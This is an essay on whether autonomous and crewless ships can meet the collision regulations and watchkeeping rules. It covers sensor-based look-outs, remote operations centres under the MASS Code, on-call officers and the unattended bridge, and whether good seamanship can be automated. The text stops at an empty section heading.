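Suppose the cargo ship in the earlier example runs into fog, and its thermal camera picks up a ship two miles away, crossing from port. In clear weather, the cargo ship would be the stand-on vessel. Under Rule 19, which applies in fog, neither ship is the stand-on vessel, and each must act in good time if a close-quarters situation is developing. Software that treated the thermal image as sight would hold course and wait for the other ship to give way. The other ship's crew, who have only a radar echo, would not know that the software was treating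 their ship as the give-way vessel.

Norton Rose Fulbright conclude that an infrared image must not change the legal position, and that the system has to account for the limits of human eyesight to choose the right rules. It therefore has to estimate what a person would fail to see, which it could do by comparing sensors. If radar and the thermal camera both show a ship at two miles but an ordinary camera does not, human visibility in that direction is probably less than two miles. The estimate will be least reliable near the limit of visibility, where patches of fog drift between the ships. Officers have the same difficulty, although two officers looking into the same fog have similar eyesight.

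Norton Rose Fulbright also raises the possibility of deleting Rule 19, which it says "has been confusing generations of seafarers since 1977". Every ship would then follow one set of rules in all weathers and rely on its instruments in restricted visibility. The change would suit autonomous ships, but it would place a heavy burden on small vessels with poor radar or none.

Rule 3(k) can reasonably be read to cover crewless ships. Its test is whether one ship "can be observed" from the other, which describes the visibility between them and does not require anyone to be looking. If the rule required an actual human observer, two crewless ships meeting on a clear day would never be in sight of one another, and the crossing and head-on rules would never apply between them, a result few people would defend. It is more sensible to ask whether a person with normal eyesight could see one ship from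 the other. The answer determines which rules apply, but what sort of look-out the ship must keep is a separate question under Rule 5.

### One person on the bridge at night

COLREG leaves open how many people keep the look-out, but STCW allows the officer of the watch to be the sole look-out only in daylight, and only when conditions are clearly safe. Under an early IMO resolution on watchkeeping, the officer had to assess the situation carefully on each occasion and establish "without doubt" that keeping the look-out alone was safe. The relevant factors included the weather, visibility, traffic density, nearby hazards, and any traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way lanes for ships).

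Software could measure most of these factors, and together they closely resemble the operational envelope of an autonomous ship. But the assessment was meant to decide whether one alert person could manage alone, and it always kept that person in place.

Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency considers it "dangerous and irresponsible" for the officer of the watch to be the sole look-out in darkness or restricted visibility. In a separate notice, the agency strongly advised ships against this at night after a container ship and its cargo were lost in British waters, causing oil pollution.

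In 1991, IMO allowed shipowners to test this restriction. Its circular MSC/Circ.566 set provisional guidelines for trials in which the officer of the watch was the sole look-out in darkness. About thirty ships took part, according to AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*. Initial results indicated "at least the same degree of safety and pollution prevention" as the traditional arrangement. Even so, in circular MSC/Circ.733 of June 1996, IMO called on Administrations to discontinue the trials indefinitely.

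The trials seem to have stopped at least partly for political reasons. Marine Link's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, a news item from the 1990s, reports that they stopped after pressure from several member States and then resumed, with the results due at the end of 1997. That schedule is hard to reconcile with the circular of June 1996. Neither account attributes the stop to an accident on a trial ship.

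The evidence for a sole look-out was thin, although supporters of automation present the episode as a good idea that IMO abandoned despite the evidence. If thirty ships had each kept a sole look-out for three years without a collision, those 90 ship-years would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above one collision in 30 ship-years. Collisions could become considerably more frequent and still stay below that rate. AJOT's account also comes from an announcement by Groke Technologies, a Finnish company that sells look-out technology and would profit from a change in the rules.

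In March 2023, the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, revived the proposal and asked IMO to revoke the old circulars, arguing that new technology "may possibly surpass human detection capabilities". The Dutch shipowners' association added that a crew member released from the night look-out could work by day, which would reduce stress on board. In February 2025, IMO's sub-committee on training and watchkeeping agreed that STCW regulation I/13, on trials, also covers trials of autonomous ships, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* (2025). The regulation lets an Administration test alternative ways of performing a duty if they are at least as safe as the usual way.

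Mexico and Nigeria then proposed safeguards for trials that replace the second look-out with technology. The Nautical Institute's *IMO's Maritime Safety Committee* (2025) reports that they wrote their paper with a professional body for navigators. At the Maritime Safety Committee's session in June 2025, some speakers said such trials could significantly compromise safety. Others wanted international supervision, a time limit, independent data and at least two people awake on duty. According to the session's draft report, IMO decided to set the paper aside until the MASS Code was complete. The committee adopted the Code in May 2026, which removed that reason for delay.

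The demand for two people awake shows how far the debate still is from an empty bridge. A trial with a second person on duty can safely compare what the cameras report with what people see, but it cannot show what happens when the cameras miss something and nobody is there to notice. States have argued for more than thirty years about replacing one of the two people on the bridge in darkness, so these trials set no precedent for a fully autonomous ship, which replaces both. Such a ship might still be exempt from the rule, because one view at the June session was that STCW applies only to seafarers on board. On that view, a ship with nobody on board would have to follow Rule 5 but not the STCW rules on who may keep the look-out.

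Conventional ships do not always meet the standard either. In March 2025, the cargo ship *Solong* struck the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the east coast of England. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports that British investigators found no dedicated look-out on either ship, although visibility was patchy. The investigators called for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers and observed that people can be reluctant to use their equipment's warning functions. A fair comparison would therefore measure sensors against the look-out that ships actually keep, as well as the one the law describes. But a flag State cannot approve a system merely because some crews break the rules.

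### What the sensors must detect

Classification societies are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and carry out inspections for many flag States. Margat and Stadermann quote guidelines from two of them, DNV (2021) and Bureau Veritas (2019). Both sets of guidelines predate the MASS Code.

| Task | Standard | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Field of vision | 360 degrees around the ship | DNV |
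| Ships, buoys and lighthouses | Detect them in any direction while the ship pitches and rolls | DNV |
| Lights and shapes | Detect and recognise those that COLREG describes | DNV |
| Sound and light signals | Detect and recognise those that COLREG describes | DNV |
| Life raft or person in the water | Detect at up to several hundred metres | Bureau Veritas |

Only Bureau Veritas specifies a distance for a particular object, and that distance is short. A ship at 15 knots covers 500 metres in about 65 seconds, during which a loaded freighter can hardly stop and may not be able to turn clear. The requirement makes sense for noticing people who need rescue, which is one of the look-out's tasks under STCW, but it gives much less assurance that the ship will avoid running them down.

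Margat and Stadermann describe a system of cameras with a combined resolution of just over 100 megapixels that searches in all directions for objects up to five kilometres away. If the picture covers 30 degrees from top to bottom, each degree gets about 96 pixels, and one pixel corresponds to about 90 centimetres at five kilometres. At that distance, a life raft three metres wide would fill three pixels, and a swimmer's head less than a third of one. At 500 metres, the raft would be 33 pixels wide and the head nearly three. These figures leave out waves, spray and glare, which make the task harder. A normal human eye resolves roughly 60 points per degree, so the system records slightly more detail than a look-out sees without binoculars, and it covers every direction at once.

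How often software detects an object depends on more than the camera's resolution. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes about 2.6 million frames a day. A program that wrongly reported a boat in one frame out of 100,000 would raise about 26 false alarms a day. Designers reduce false alarms by requiring an object to appear in several frames before the system accepts it. This can delay the detection of a real boat, or cause the system to miss a small one that is visible only on the crests of waves. A claim that a system "sees better than a human" is therefore hard to assess without the size and type of the object, the distance, the sea state, the light, and the rate of false alarms.

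Manufacturers already sell such systems to ships with crews. Maritime Professional's *Tech Talk* mentions Orca AI's Co-Captain, launched in November 2025, which lets ships warn one another about vessels that do not transmit AIS, among other risks. SEA.AI has linked its computer vision to a monitoring platform so that crews can review incidents after a voyage. Such products may well help an officer who is also looking out of the window, but they can still miss too much to work alone, since the officer catches some of their errors.

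A lit ship can be easier to find at night because it stands out against a dark sea, but the software must then interpret its lights. Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking another if at night it can see only the other's sternlight and neither of the coloured sidelights. Under Rule 14, it is meeting another head-on if it sees the masthead lights in a line, both sidelights, or all of them. COLREG requires the masthead lights of a ship of 50 metres or more to be visible at six miles, but its sidelights only at three. The faint white light in the earlier example could therefore be the sternlight of a ship ahead, a small boat at anchor, or the masthead light of a vessel whose red or green sidelight is still too faint to see. An officer keeps watching and takes bearings until it is clear which it is, and a program must also be able to leave the question open until then.

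Margat and Stadermann describe two further difficulties. When the ship rolls, a light moves about in the picture, and the software may count it as several lights. With the camera just described, a roll of ten degrees moves a light on the beam up or down by nearly 1,000 pixels. Many buoys also have to be identified by the rhythm of their flashes. One type of channel mark shows two flashes, then one more, so the software has to track the light long enough to establish that all three come from the same buoy. They suggest checking each light against AIS and the chart. That should work well for buoys and merchant ships, but it doesn't help detect an unlit fishing boat without AIS, which a look-out by sight is especially needed to find.

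Officers on fast modern ships already overlook many lights and rely on radar and AIS instead, according to Margat and Stadermann. If so, human look-outs differ less from automated ones, but an owner could hardly use this as a defence in court. Norton Rose Fulbright note that courts have treated overreliance on technology as a failure of good seamanship.

To replace hearing, a system has to pick a ship's whistle out of wind and engine noise, count the blasts, find their direction and match them to a vessel. One short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", so if the software matches it to the wrong ship, it will expect the wrong ship to turn. Radio conversations are harder still, because speakers have many accents and often don't make clear which ship they are on. American courts have held ships liable for collisions when their crews failed to use sound signals properly or to monitor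 the radio. Marine Link calls it an open question whether speech and sound recognition will satisfy the courts.

### Sending the picture ashore

A person could still keep the look-out remotely, using a live view in every direction to spot hazards such as an unlit boat. Under DNV's guidelines, the video would have to be continuous, with enough resolution, colour depth and frames per second for the operator to detect objects as well as someone on a manned bridge could.

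Margat and Stadermann estimate that transmitting video from the 100-megapixel system at 30 frames a second would need a link of about 150 megabits per second, which they say no satellite link or medium-range radio cell could carry. The figure must already include heavy compression, because the raw video, at 24 bits per pixel, would be 72 gigabits per second, nearly 500 times as much. Stadermann first published the estimate with a colleague in 2023, and satellite links are getting faster, so the obstacle may not last. The link would still have to hold that rate in heavy rain and far from land, for every ship that relied on it. DNV also calls continuous video challenging for a whole voyage and sees more use for it in short phases such as docking.

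Delay is a separate problem that more bandwidth does not necessarily solve. An operator ashore sees a danger late, and the steering command is delayed again on its way back to the ship. Margat and Stadermann regard this as a serious weakness in any plan that depends on a person ashore to override the system in an emergency.

A fully autonomous ship can analyse and store its video on board, so it doesn't have to send most of it ashore. At 150 megabits per second, the cameras produce about 1.6 terabytes a day, so the 30 days of records that IMO expects would take up roughly 49 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. When the system needs help, it can send a small part of the picture. A two-megapixel section at five frames a second would need only about half a megabit per second at the same compression, a modest load for a satellite link. But software decides which section to send and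 when. If it has missed the unlit boat, the operator ashore will receive no picture of it and have no reason to ask for one.

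## The officer of the watch: whether a bridge may be left unattended

The rules for the officer of the watch leave much less room for automation than the look-out rule, because they specify both the officer and where that officer must be. An owner who replaces the look-out with cameras can argue that Rule 5 of COLREG binds the vessel and does not specify a person. But Regulation VIII/2 of STCW, in the version IMO adopted in 2010, requires officers in charge of the navigational watch to be "physically present" throughout their periods of duty, either on the bridge itself or in a "directly associated location". The regulation's examples of such a location are the chartroom and the bridge control room.

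### Presence on the bridge

The detailed mandatory standards in section A-VIII/2 of the STCW Code are stricter still and require the officer to stay on the bridge itself until relieved. IMO lets the officer step into a separate chartroom only briefly, for essential navigational work, and only after making sure that it is safe to do so and that the look-out continues.

An owner cannot treat the software as the officer's relief, because the relief must be an officer with a qualification under STCW, which only a person can obtain. STCW also lets States issue alternative certificates, but IMO does not allow States to reduce the number of crew on board on the basis of these certificates alone. Some of the handover rules would still work fairly well if the officer started the system, checked it and handed over the watch to it. For example, the outgoing officer must keep the watch and notify the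 master if the relief seems incapable, and a good self-test might reveal more than a glance at a tired colleague does.

The opening paragraph of the same regulation requires a safe continuous watch on all seagoing ships at all times. This defeats a subtler argument, based on the words "periods of duty", that nobody has to be present if no officer is on duty while the software navigates. The owner would have to reply that the software keeps the watch, which again raises the problem of the missing qualification.

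An owner's lawyer could argue that the standards' ban on an unattended bridge is not absolute. It appears in a list of factors to take into account when deciding who stands the watch, alongside the weather and radio duties, and a factor can in principle be outweighed. I don't expect this argument to persuade a court, because the ban is unqualified and the officer's duty to stay appears separately.

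### The autopilot and the sleeping officer

SOLAS is easier to reconcile with an empty bridge, at least in good conditions. The text of its navigation chapter that the Danish Maritime Authority published in 2003 requires ships of 10,000 gross tonnage or more to have a heading or track control system, or other means of keeping automatically to a heading or track. Regulation V/24 then governs how ships use such systems. shipinspection.eu's *What does SOLAS require regarding the use of steering gear at sea?* lists four requirements:

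- In heavy traffic, restricted visibility and other hazardous situations, it must be possible to establish manual control of the steering immediately.
- In those situations, the officer must have a qualified helmsman available without delay.
- A responsible officer must make or supervise every change between automatic and manual steering.
- The crew must test the manual steering after prolonged use of the autopilot.

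Irish rules of 2020, printed in the Irish Statute Book, require the test after every 24 hours of continuous use. They also require the master to arrange for the helmsman before the ship enters heavy traffic and whenever visibility is likely to become restricted, but only "where practicable".

The two requirements about immediate control and the helmsman do not apply on a clear, empty ocean. They would therefore begin to apply at about the point where an operational envelope that excludes fog and heavy traffic ends. The transition is difficult because the system has to call the crew before the fog arrives. A person ashore could perhaps provide the manual control, since the override under the MASS Code should give control immediately. Control over a satellite link is "immediate" only if the link is working and the delay is short enough.

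SOLAS also requires a bridge navigational watch alarm system, which checks whether the officer is awake. IMO added this requirement after the Danish text appeared. The system must operate whenever the ship is under way at sea. The officer has to reset it every three to twelve minutes, depending on the setting, usually by pressing a button. If nobody does, a light flashes on the bridge. An alarm sounds there 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds it sounds where the master or a back-up officer can hear it.

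At the longest setting, the master hears the alarm twelve and a half minutes after the last reset, by which time a ship at 15 knots has covered about three miles. In the crossing example, where two ships six miles apart were 17 minutes from collision, the master would have four and a half minutes left. The alarm limits the damage if an officer falls asleep, but having one does not entitle the officer to leave the bridge. On a deliberately empty bridge, it would wake the master several times an hour. Software could reset the alarm instead, but the alarm would then check only that the software was running.

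### From shore, on call, or not at all

Descriptions of crewless ships often fail to distinguish three arrangements. In a watch from shore, a person in a remote operations centre monitors the ship throughout. In a watch on call, a qualified person, on board or ashore, sleeps or does other work and responds to an alarm. In the third, software navigates and no person has the watch.

| Arrangement | When another ship approaches | If the software misses that ship |
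|---|---|---|
| Watch from shore | The operator sees the encounter develop and can intervene | The operator may still notice it |
| Watch on call | The officer comes if the software raises an alarm | The officer hears nothing |
| No watch by any person | The software acts alone | Nobody knows, and nobody had the duty to know |

An officer on call therefore adds protection only against problems that the software recognises, although a named officer remains answerable for the rest.

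In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive of the uncrewed-vessel operator Ocean Infinity, describes a watch kept from shore. Haagensen writes that in the company's coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, operators in a control centre oversee several vessels at once and intervene when necessary, and that "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended." By contrast, Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support, which is closer to a watch on call. Both arrangements could use the same room and screens, so a photograph of a control centre does not establish that anyone is keeping a watch.

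The number of ships per operator also matters. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, examined a shore centre in which one bridge operator and one engine operator looked after three identical ships. On average, each ship gets a third of the bridge operator's attention. An officer of the watch on a conventional ship must not have any duty that would interfere with its safe navigation, and watching a second ship could easily become such a duty once the first meets traffic.

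### What the MASS Code does for the watch

Under paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code, an Administration may consider a remote operations centre to be a location directly associated with the bridge, so that the watchkeeping provisions of STCW may also apply to remote operators. An officer at a desk in Oslo could then count as "physically present" under regulation VIII/2 while the ship is in the Indian Ocean.

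The phrase "directly associated" supports this reading because it describes a connection and sets no maximum distance. A remote operations centre with the ship's radar picture, cameras and steering controls arguably has a closer connection to navigation than a basic chartroom. However, both of the regulation's examples are places beside the bridge, from which an officer can return to the windows in seconds. The detailed standards also require the officer to keep the watch "on the bridge" and, apart from short visits to the chartroom, do not mention associated locations. An Administration that relies on paragraph 14.1.3 must therefore also interpret "bridge" broadly, and a non-mandatory code cannot amend the treaty to support that interpretation.

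One delegation raised a similar concern at the Maritime Safety Committee's session in May 2026. According to IMO, the delegation argued that the new paragraphs should not change mandatory requirements such as those for bridge watchkeeping, although it acknowledged that interpretations might vary. It also thought there was too little experience of how remote operations centres perform to decide whether such a centre could count as directly associated with the bridge, and wanted to wait for evidence from the experience-building phase. The committee referred the matter to its working group, which reaffirmed the text. IMO plans to write guidance on training, certification and watchkeeping during the experience-building phase and to develop mandatory standards later.

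The delegation was right about the evidence, but waiting also has a drawback, because a crewless ship can hardly provide experience of a watch kept from shore until some Administration accepts one. A permission that each Administration may decline is a reasonable way to begin, but it is only weak support for the claim that STCW has always allowed such a watch.

Paragraph 14.1.3 changes where the officer may be but does not relax the duty to be present. If STCW applies to remote operators, they must stay at their stations until a qualified colleague relieves them, and they may not take on duties that interfere with the watch. This is in tension with another part of the Code, which provides for some workstations to show alerts from several ships and to let operators pass the alerts for selected ships to another station. An Administration could reconcile the two by allowing one operator to watch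 several ships in open water and requiring a transfer as soon as one ship meets traffic.

Paragraph 14.3 is looser on watchkeeping. IMO allows remote operators to keep a safe watch without being on board, and to share the watch with the crew if the lines of authority are clear. It asks for "an appropriate and effective watch or watches" for the safety of the ship, which is much the same phrase that regulation VIII/2 of STCW uses for ships at anchor or moored. For a ship at anchor, the standards require a continuous navigational watch only if the master considers it necessary.

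Supporters of the watch on call can use this history. If an appropriate and effective watch at anchor need not always be a continuous navigational watch, perhaps the same is true on an empty ocean, where there may be no other ship within 50 miles. The argument's weakness is that a ship crossing the ocean is moving. An anchored ship meets trouble mainly when something else moves or its anchor drags, but a ship at 15 knots covers 120 miles in eight hours and may run into fog, ice or a fishing fleet in that time.

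The rest of paragraph 14.3 also points towards a person who is awake. Watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness", which makes little sense for someone asleep in a cabin. But under the Code, the master should receive alerts at all times and dedicated people should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds, and an officer on call could meet both expectations. An Administration could therefore accept a watch on call under the Code without obvious error, although the wording fits a watch from shore better.

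Neither paragraph 14.1.3 nor paragraph 14.3 covers a ship with nobody on watch and nobody on call. Paragraph 14.1.3 depends on a remote operator to whom STCW can apply, and paragraph 14.3 names only crew and remote operators as watchkeepers. Elsewhere, the Code allows software to perform all four navigation sub-functions, and so to do the work of the watch, but IMO has not made software a watchkeeper.

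### The engine room as a precedent

Supporters of the unattended bridge have a good precedent in the engine room, which merchant ships have left unattended at night for decades. SOLAS permits this if the arrangements make the ship as safe in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring, as one with a manned engine room. The ship needs fire detection, protection against flooding, control of the engine from the bridge, and alarms that reach the engineers' cabins. Safety systems must shut down machinery automatically if a fault creates immediate danger. Classification societies routinely certify these ships, under notations such as DNV's E0 and the American Bureau of Shipping's ACCU.

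Under STCW, an engineer can be on watch without being in the machinery spaces. IMO defines an engineering watch partly as a period of responsibility during which the officer's physical presence in those spaces "may or may not be required". When the space is unmanned, the duty engineer must be immediately available and on call. A person can therefore already be legally responsible for a watch while asleep in a cabin, and anyone who claims that a watch by its nature requires presence has to account for this.

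Under the present law, however, the precedent counts against an unattended bridge. Regulation VIII/2 requires navigators to be physically present at all times, but two sub-paragraphs later it puts engineers on call. The drafters evidently could have written an on-call rule for the bridge as well, and they did not.

The practical analogy holds for faults in the ship's own equipment. A failed gyrocompass resembles a failed cooling pump in that a sensor detects the fault, a spare takes over and an alarm calls someone to repair it. The fault will be the same when that person arrives. The analogy fails when other ships are involved, because their crews act on what they see the ship do. Suppose the software on the cargo ship in the earlier example cannot interpret a light ahead and calls the officer. While the officer climbs the stairs, the other ship's crew notice that the cargo ship is holding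 its course, conclude that it will not give way, and start to turn. If the officer then turns in response to the situation that caused the alarm, the two manoeuvres may cancel each other out.

An unattended engine room also relies on an officer on the bridge, and leaving the bridge empty would remove that officer. The officer of the watch has to check the engine-room controls and alarms on the bridge regularly. Engineers must warn the bridge immediately, and if possible beforehand, of any action that may slow the ship or affect its steering, to give the bridge as much time as possible to respond. If the engine shuts itself down to prevent damage, the officer has to deal with a ship that is losing speed in front of other ships.

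These objections are much weaker in mid-ocean, where a ship may meet few others in a day and can usually stop without endangering anyone. The engine-room rules are therefore a reasonable model for an STCW amendment limited to such waters. IMO could set conditions for leaving the bridge unattended in the same way, though the conditions for detecting other vessels would have to be much stricter than anything in the engine-room rules.

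### The ore carrier and its predecessors

In June 2026, four organisations agreed to study a bridge that would be left empty only under defined low-risk conditions, with the crew still on board. They are the classification society American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, and Avikus, a Hyundai company that makes autonomous navigation systems. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that they chose one of Polaris's ore carriers of 325,000 tonnes deadweight because these ships spend a high proportion of their time on the open ocean.

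Polaris will examine how its ships operate and derive numerical limits from real crew behaviour, including how long people take to respond. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work and what it must be able to do. The shipbuilder will identify changes to the vessel's design, and ABS will review the concept's safety and look for gaps against current regulations. The four will then revise the concept together and publish the result. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* lists reducing labour hours as an aim, alongside safety.

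The agreement covers a study, so it is not yet evidence that an empty bridge is safe. The most useful result may be Polaris's numbers, since the older proposals for an unattended bridge contain little detail on where human operation should begin and end. Avikus expects the unattended bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. Avikus has a commercial interest in that forecast, but it is plausible because a crew on board can still repair machinery and take the ship into port.

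A 2017 report for the Danish Maritime Authority recommended considering whether to allow a periodically unmanned bridge, according to Ship Technology. In 2018, *B0*, by Lehtovaara and Tervo, set out a version for the equipment maker ABB in which the crew may hand the ship over to the machine in certain conditions. Germany's B ZERO project aimed for up to eight hours of unattended navigation within predefined limits. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, by Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, assessed that concept against the requirement that it be as safe as conventional technology.

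For *Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* (2024), Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues held a workshop in Finland where they asked eleven people from industry and research to design an unattended bridge. One group wanted a system that keeps watch at least as safely as a human officer. The participants agreed that the system must detect when it is nearing its limits early enough to call the crew, and some feared a design that left the crew unsure who was in control. They disagreed about whether an unattended bridge is needed. Some expected a shortage of seafarers, while others said that skilled crews were available elsewhere at lower wages. A workshop can identify requirements, but it cannot show that any system meets them.

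Classification societies have also begun to provide for autonomous navigation. DNV's AROS notations cover autonomous and remotely operated ships, in grades from remote control to full autonomy. A notation certifies that a ship meets the society's technical rules, but it does not release the owner from STCW, which only States can change.

The ore carrier would have a watch on call, the arrangement with the least support in law. In the study's section on crewed ships, Øie examined almost the same arrangement, with qualified operators on board, a periodically empty bridge and no monitoring from shore. The study found that Rules 2 and 5 of COLREG, regulation VIII/2 of STCW and the SOLAS regulation on manning all prevent it. Whether Rule 5 does so is debatable, because it is open to the functional reading discussed earlier. Regulation VIII/2 is a much firmer obstacle, and paragraph 14.1.3 of the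 MASS Code does not remove it, because nobody in a remote operations centre would be keeping the watch.

The arrangement that the industry considers most realistic has a weaker legal basis than an uncrewed ship watched from another continent, even though it keeps a full crew within a few minutes of the bridge. Polaris would need an exemption from STCW, an amendment to it, or an additional watch from shore.

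Being on call also has practical weaknesses. Øie's team held a two-day workshop with industry experts and identified ways a call could fail. The portable alarm may run out of battery, or the officer may leave it behind or be unable to hear it over machinery. An officer inside a cargo tank may take too long to get out. Some officers may decide not to come because the system has handled similar situations before. The team recommends that the system alert a second officer if the first does not acknowledge the alarm, sound the alarm earlier when the officer is far from the bridge, and put the ship into a fallback state if nobody responds in time.

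Frequent alarms would also reduce the working hours saved by leaving the bridge unattended. With two people normally on the bridge in darkness, eight unattended hours at night would free 16 hours of work a day. But STCW requires one of the officer's daily rest periods to last at least six hours. A single false alarm in the middle of an eight-hour night would split it into periods shorter than that, and an officer whose rest is disturbed by a call must receive adequate rest in compensation.

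Keeping the watch from shore would avoid this problem and give Polaris a better legal argument. One operator watching three ore carriers at night would replace six people on their bridges, so most of the saving would remain. Polaris would then have to persuade the flag State that an operator watching three ships has no duty that interferes with the safe navigation of any of them.

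## Good seamanship: whether judgement can be written down or learned

COLREG leaves many decisions to whoever keeps the watch, on board or ashore, and software that navigates alone has to make them too. The regulations require a give-way vessel to act early but don't state how early, and in an emergency they may require a ship to break one of their own rules. Good seamanship, the standard of skill and care expected of competent seafarers, is supposed to fill these gaps. Margat and Stadermann quote Zhou and co-authors, who call it "the spiritual core running through COLREGs".

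### Where the rules rely on judgement

Four rules depend on good seamanship most directly:

- **Rule 2(a)** denies the vessel, owner, master and crew any excuse for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances require. Obeying the other rules is therefore not always enough.
- **Rule 2(b)** requires regard for all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger.
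- **Rule 8** requires action to avoid collision to be positive, in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel to notice.
- **Rule 17** tells the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. It may act once the other vessel is apparently not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

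Good seamanship under these rules requires at least three abilities, though people discuss it as if it were one. Some of these abilities are harder to automate than others.

The most common task is to apply a vague standard, such as "early", "substantial" or "ample time". Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, notes that COLREG gives programmers no figures in miles, minutes or degrees for these words. Mariners do put numbers on them when asked. Porathe cites general guidance from the Nautical Institute on how far apart ships should pass. In Teare (2022), an English judgment on the collision between the *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra I*, the court's nautical assessors, who are experienced mariners advising the judge, gave figures for the approaches to a port.

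| Waters | Passing distance (nautical miles) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 2 | Nautical Institute guidance |
| Restricted waters | 1 | Nautical Institute guidance |
| Pilot boarding area outside a port | At least 0.3 | Court's assessors |
| Inside a narrow channel, on opposite headings and in contact | Less than 0.1 | Court's assessors |

The largest figure is more than twenty times the smallest. Any of them is easy to program, but the system also has to recognise which one fits the present case, including cases that fall between the rows. Porathe opposes writing such numbers into COLREG, because the text would become very long and still miss some situations, and because ships and training change. He would keep the law general and give each algorithm precise limits. That seems sensible, since a court can then reject a designer's number without a treaty amendment.

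To depart from a clear rule, the officer has to know what it requires and see that obeying it would cause the accident. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court's decision on the same collision, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) read the permission to depart narrowly. They allow only a limited departure that meets a "stern test of necessity", and they cite a textbook's requirement of clear proof that obedience would have caused the danger. They also regard compliance with the rules as a first principle of good seamanship. An owner therefore could not defend a ship whose software ignored the crossing rules whenever it calculated a more efficient way past.

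Good seamanship also involves predicting what another mariner will do. Applying Rule 17 on a stand-on vessel requires judging whether the other crew has noticed the vessel and intends to turn. This takes both knowledge of the rules, since most crews follow them, and knowledge of people.

### The argument from experience

Opponents of replacing the bridge team can make a serious case from these rules. COLREG calls for judgement in situations that its instructions don't cover. Officers acquire that judgement over years of watches, and much of it consists of unwritten habits that they could not fully describe to a programmer. The law also seems to require a person to exercise it, since the standard is the practice of "seamen". A program could therefore follow every written instruction and still lack the judgement that the drafters assumed.

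Margat and Stadermann found few references to good seamanship in the classification societies' guidelines, and those few concern people. Bureau Veritas expects the crew and remote operators to adapt speed and course according to "normal prudent seamanship", and the American Bureau of Shipping applies the rule of good seamanship to the remote operator. Neither provision fits a ship on which the remote operator intervenes only in exceptional cases.

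Supporters can reply that courts judge conduct by an objective standard. Margat and Stadermann quote Trowers, who defines the standard as that of "the average good master and crew" and says it requires no extraordinary ability. In the *Ever Smart* case, Teare asked the assessors by what time the people on board could reasonably have appreciated the danger, what they should then have done, and when. A manoeuvre that met this standard would have been good seamanship whether it came from thirty years at sea or from a checklist. On this reading, the "ordinary practice of seamen" is a standard for conduct and does not restrict who or what may meet it.

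The reply is right about the manoeuvre, but courts also examine part of how a decision was made. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty information, and Briggs and Hamblen record that the trial judge blamed the *Ever Smart* for such assumptions as well as for its poor look-out. These are faults in gathering and using information, which a court could find as easily in a software log as in a bridge recording. No finding in the case depended on whether the officers had the right kind of experience. Someone must still answer for a breach of an objective standard, so the reply shows only that software might perform this part of the officer's work.

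One rejoinder is that good seamanship has no agreed definition to test software against. For *The Intangible Concept of Good Seamanship* (2020), Aalberg and Bye asked 731 seafarers what the term meant to them. The answers varied widely, with notable differences by age, type of vessel and position on board. According to Margat and Stadermann, safety on board was the most important element, and crew cooperation, skills and knowledge also mattered. Younger seafarers and those more used to complex modern equipment seemed to value good seamanship less.

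Most of these answers concern life on board as much as avoiding other ships. Software cannot cooperate with shipmates on an empty vessel, but that has little to do with whether it gives way in time. The survey therefore shows that the word "seamanship" is a poor specification, but not whether the same seafarers would disagree about how to handle a particular crossing situation.

For *Re-boxing seamanship*, Kongsvik, Haavik and colleagues interviewed 15 seafarers on two offshore service vessels and observed them at work. They concluded that technical and administrative changes were challenging the traditional idea of seamanship. In Norwegian SciTech News' *A worker on the bridge of a ship* (2020), Haavik notes that regulations still require good seamanship and investigators can find that a crew lacked it, so it matters what professionals now understand by the term. If ordinary practice comes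 to mean following the equipment's advice, the standard will be easier for an algorithm to meet, but this may not make ships safer.

States certify officers without a definition of good seamanship, so the lack of one is also less damaging than it sounds. Examiners and courts rely on experienced mariners to recognise good seamanship in a particular case, and could assess a program's manoeuvres in the same way.

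Unforeseen cases are a more serious problem. Rule 2 exists because the drafters knew they could not list every danger, whereas a test programme contains only situations somebody thought of. Porathe doubts that code could ever be long enough to cover every case. An officer who meets something for the first time can draw on general knowledge of ships, weather and people, which a planner that receives only positions and velocities lacks.

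A fallback state helps only if the system recognises that the situation is strange and has time to enter that state, which immediate danger may not allow. Supporters can point out that ordinary breaches of the rules matter more often than exotic emergencies. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of COLREG were the largest contributing factor. A machine that merely obeyed the rules could therefore prevent many accidents. This is a good argument for letting software navigate, but it would not excuse a ship that failed to take an obvious precaution because nobody had programmed it to.

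### A tanker waiting for its pilot

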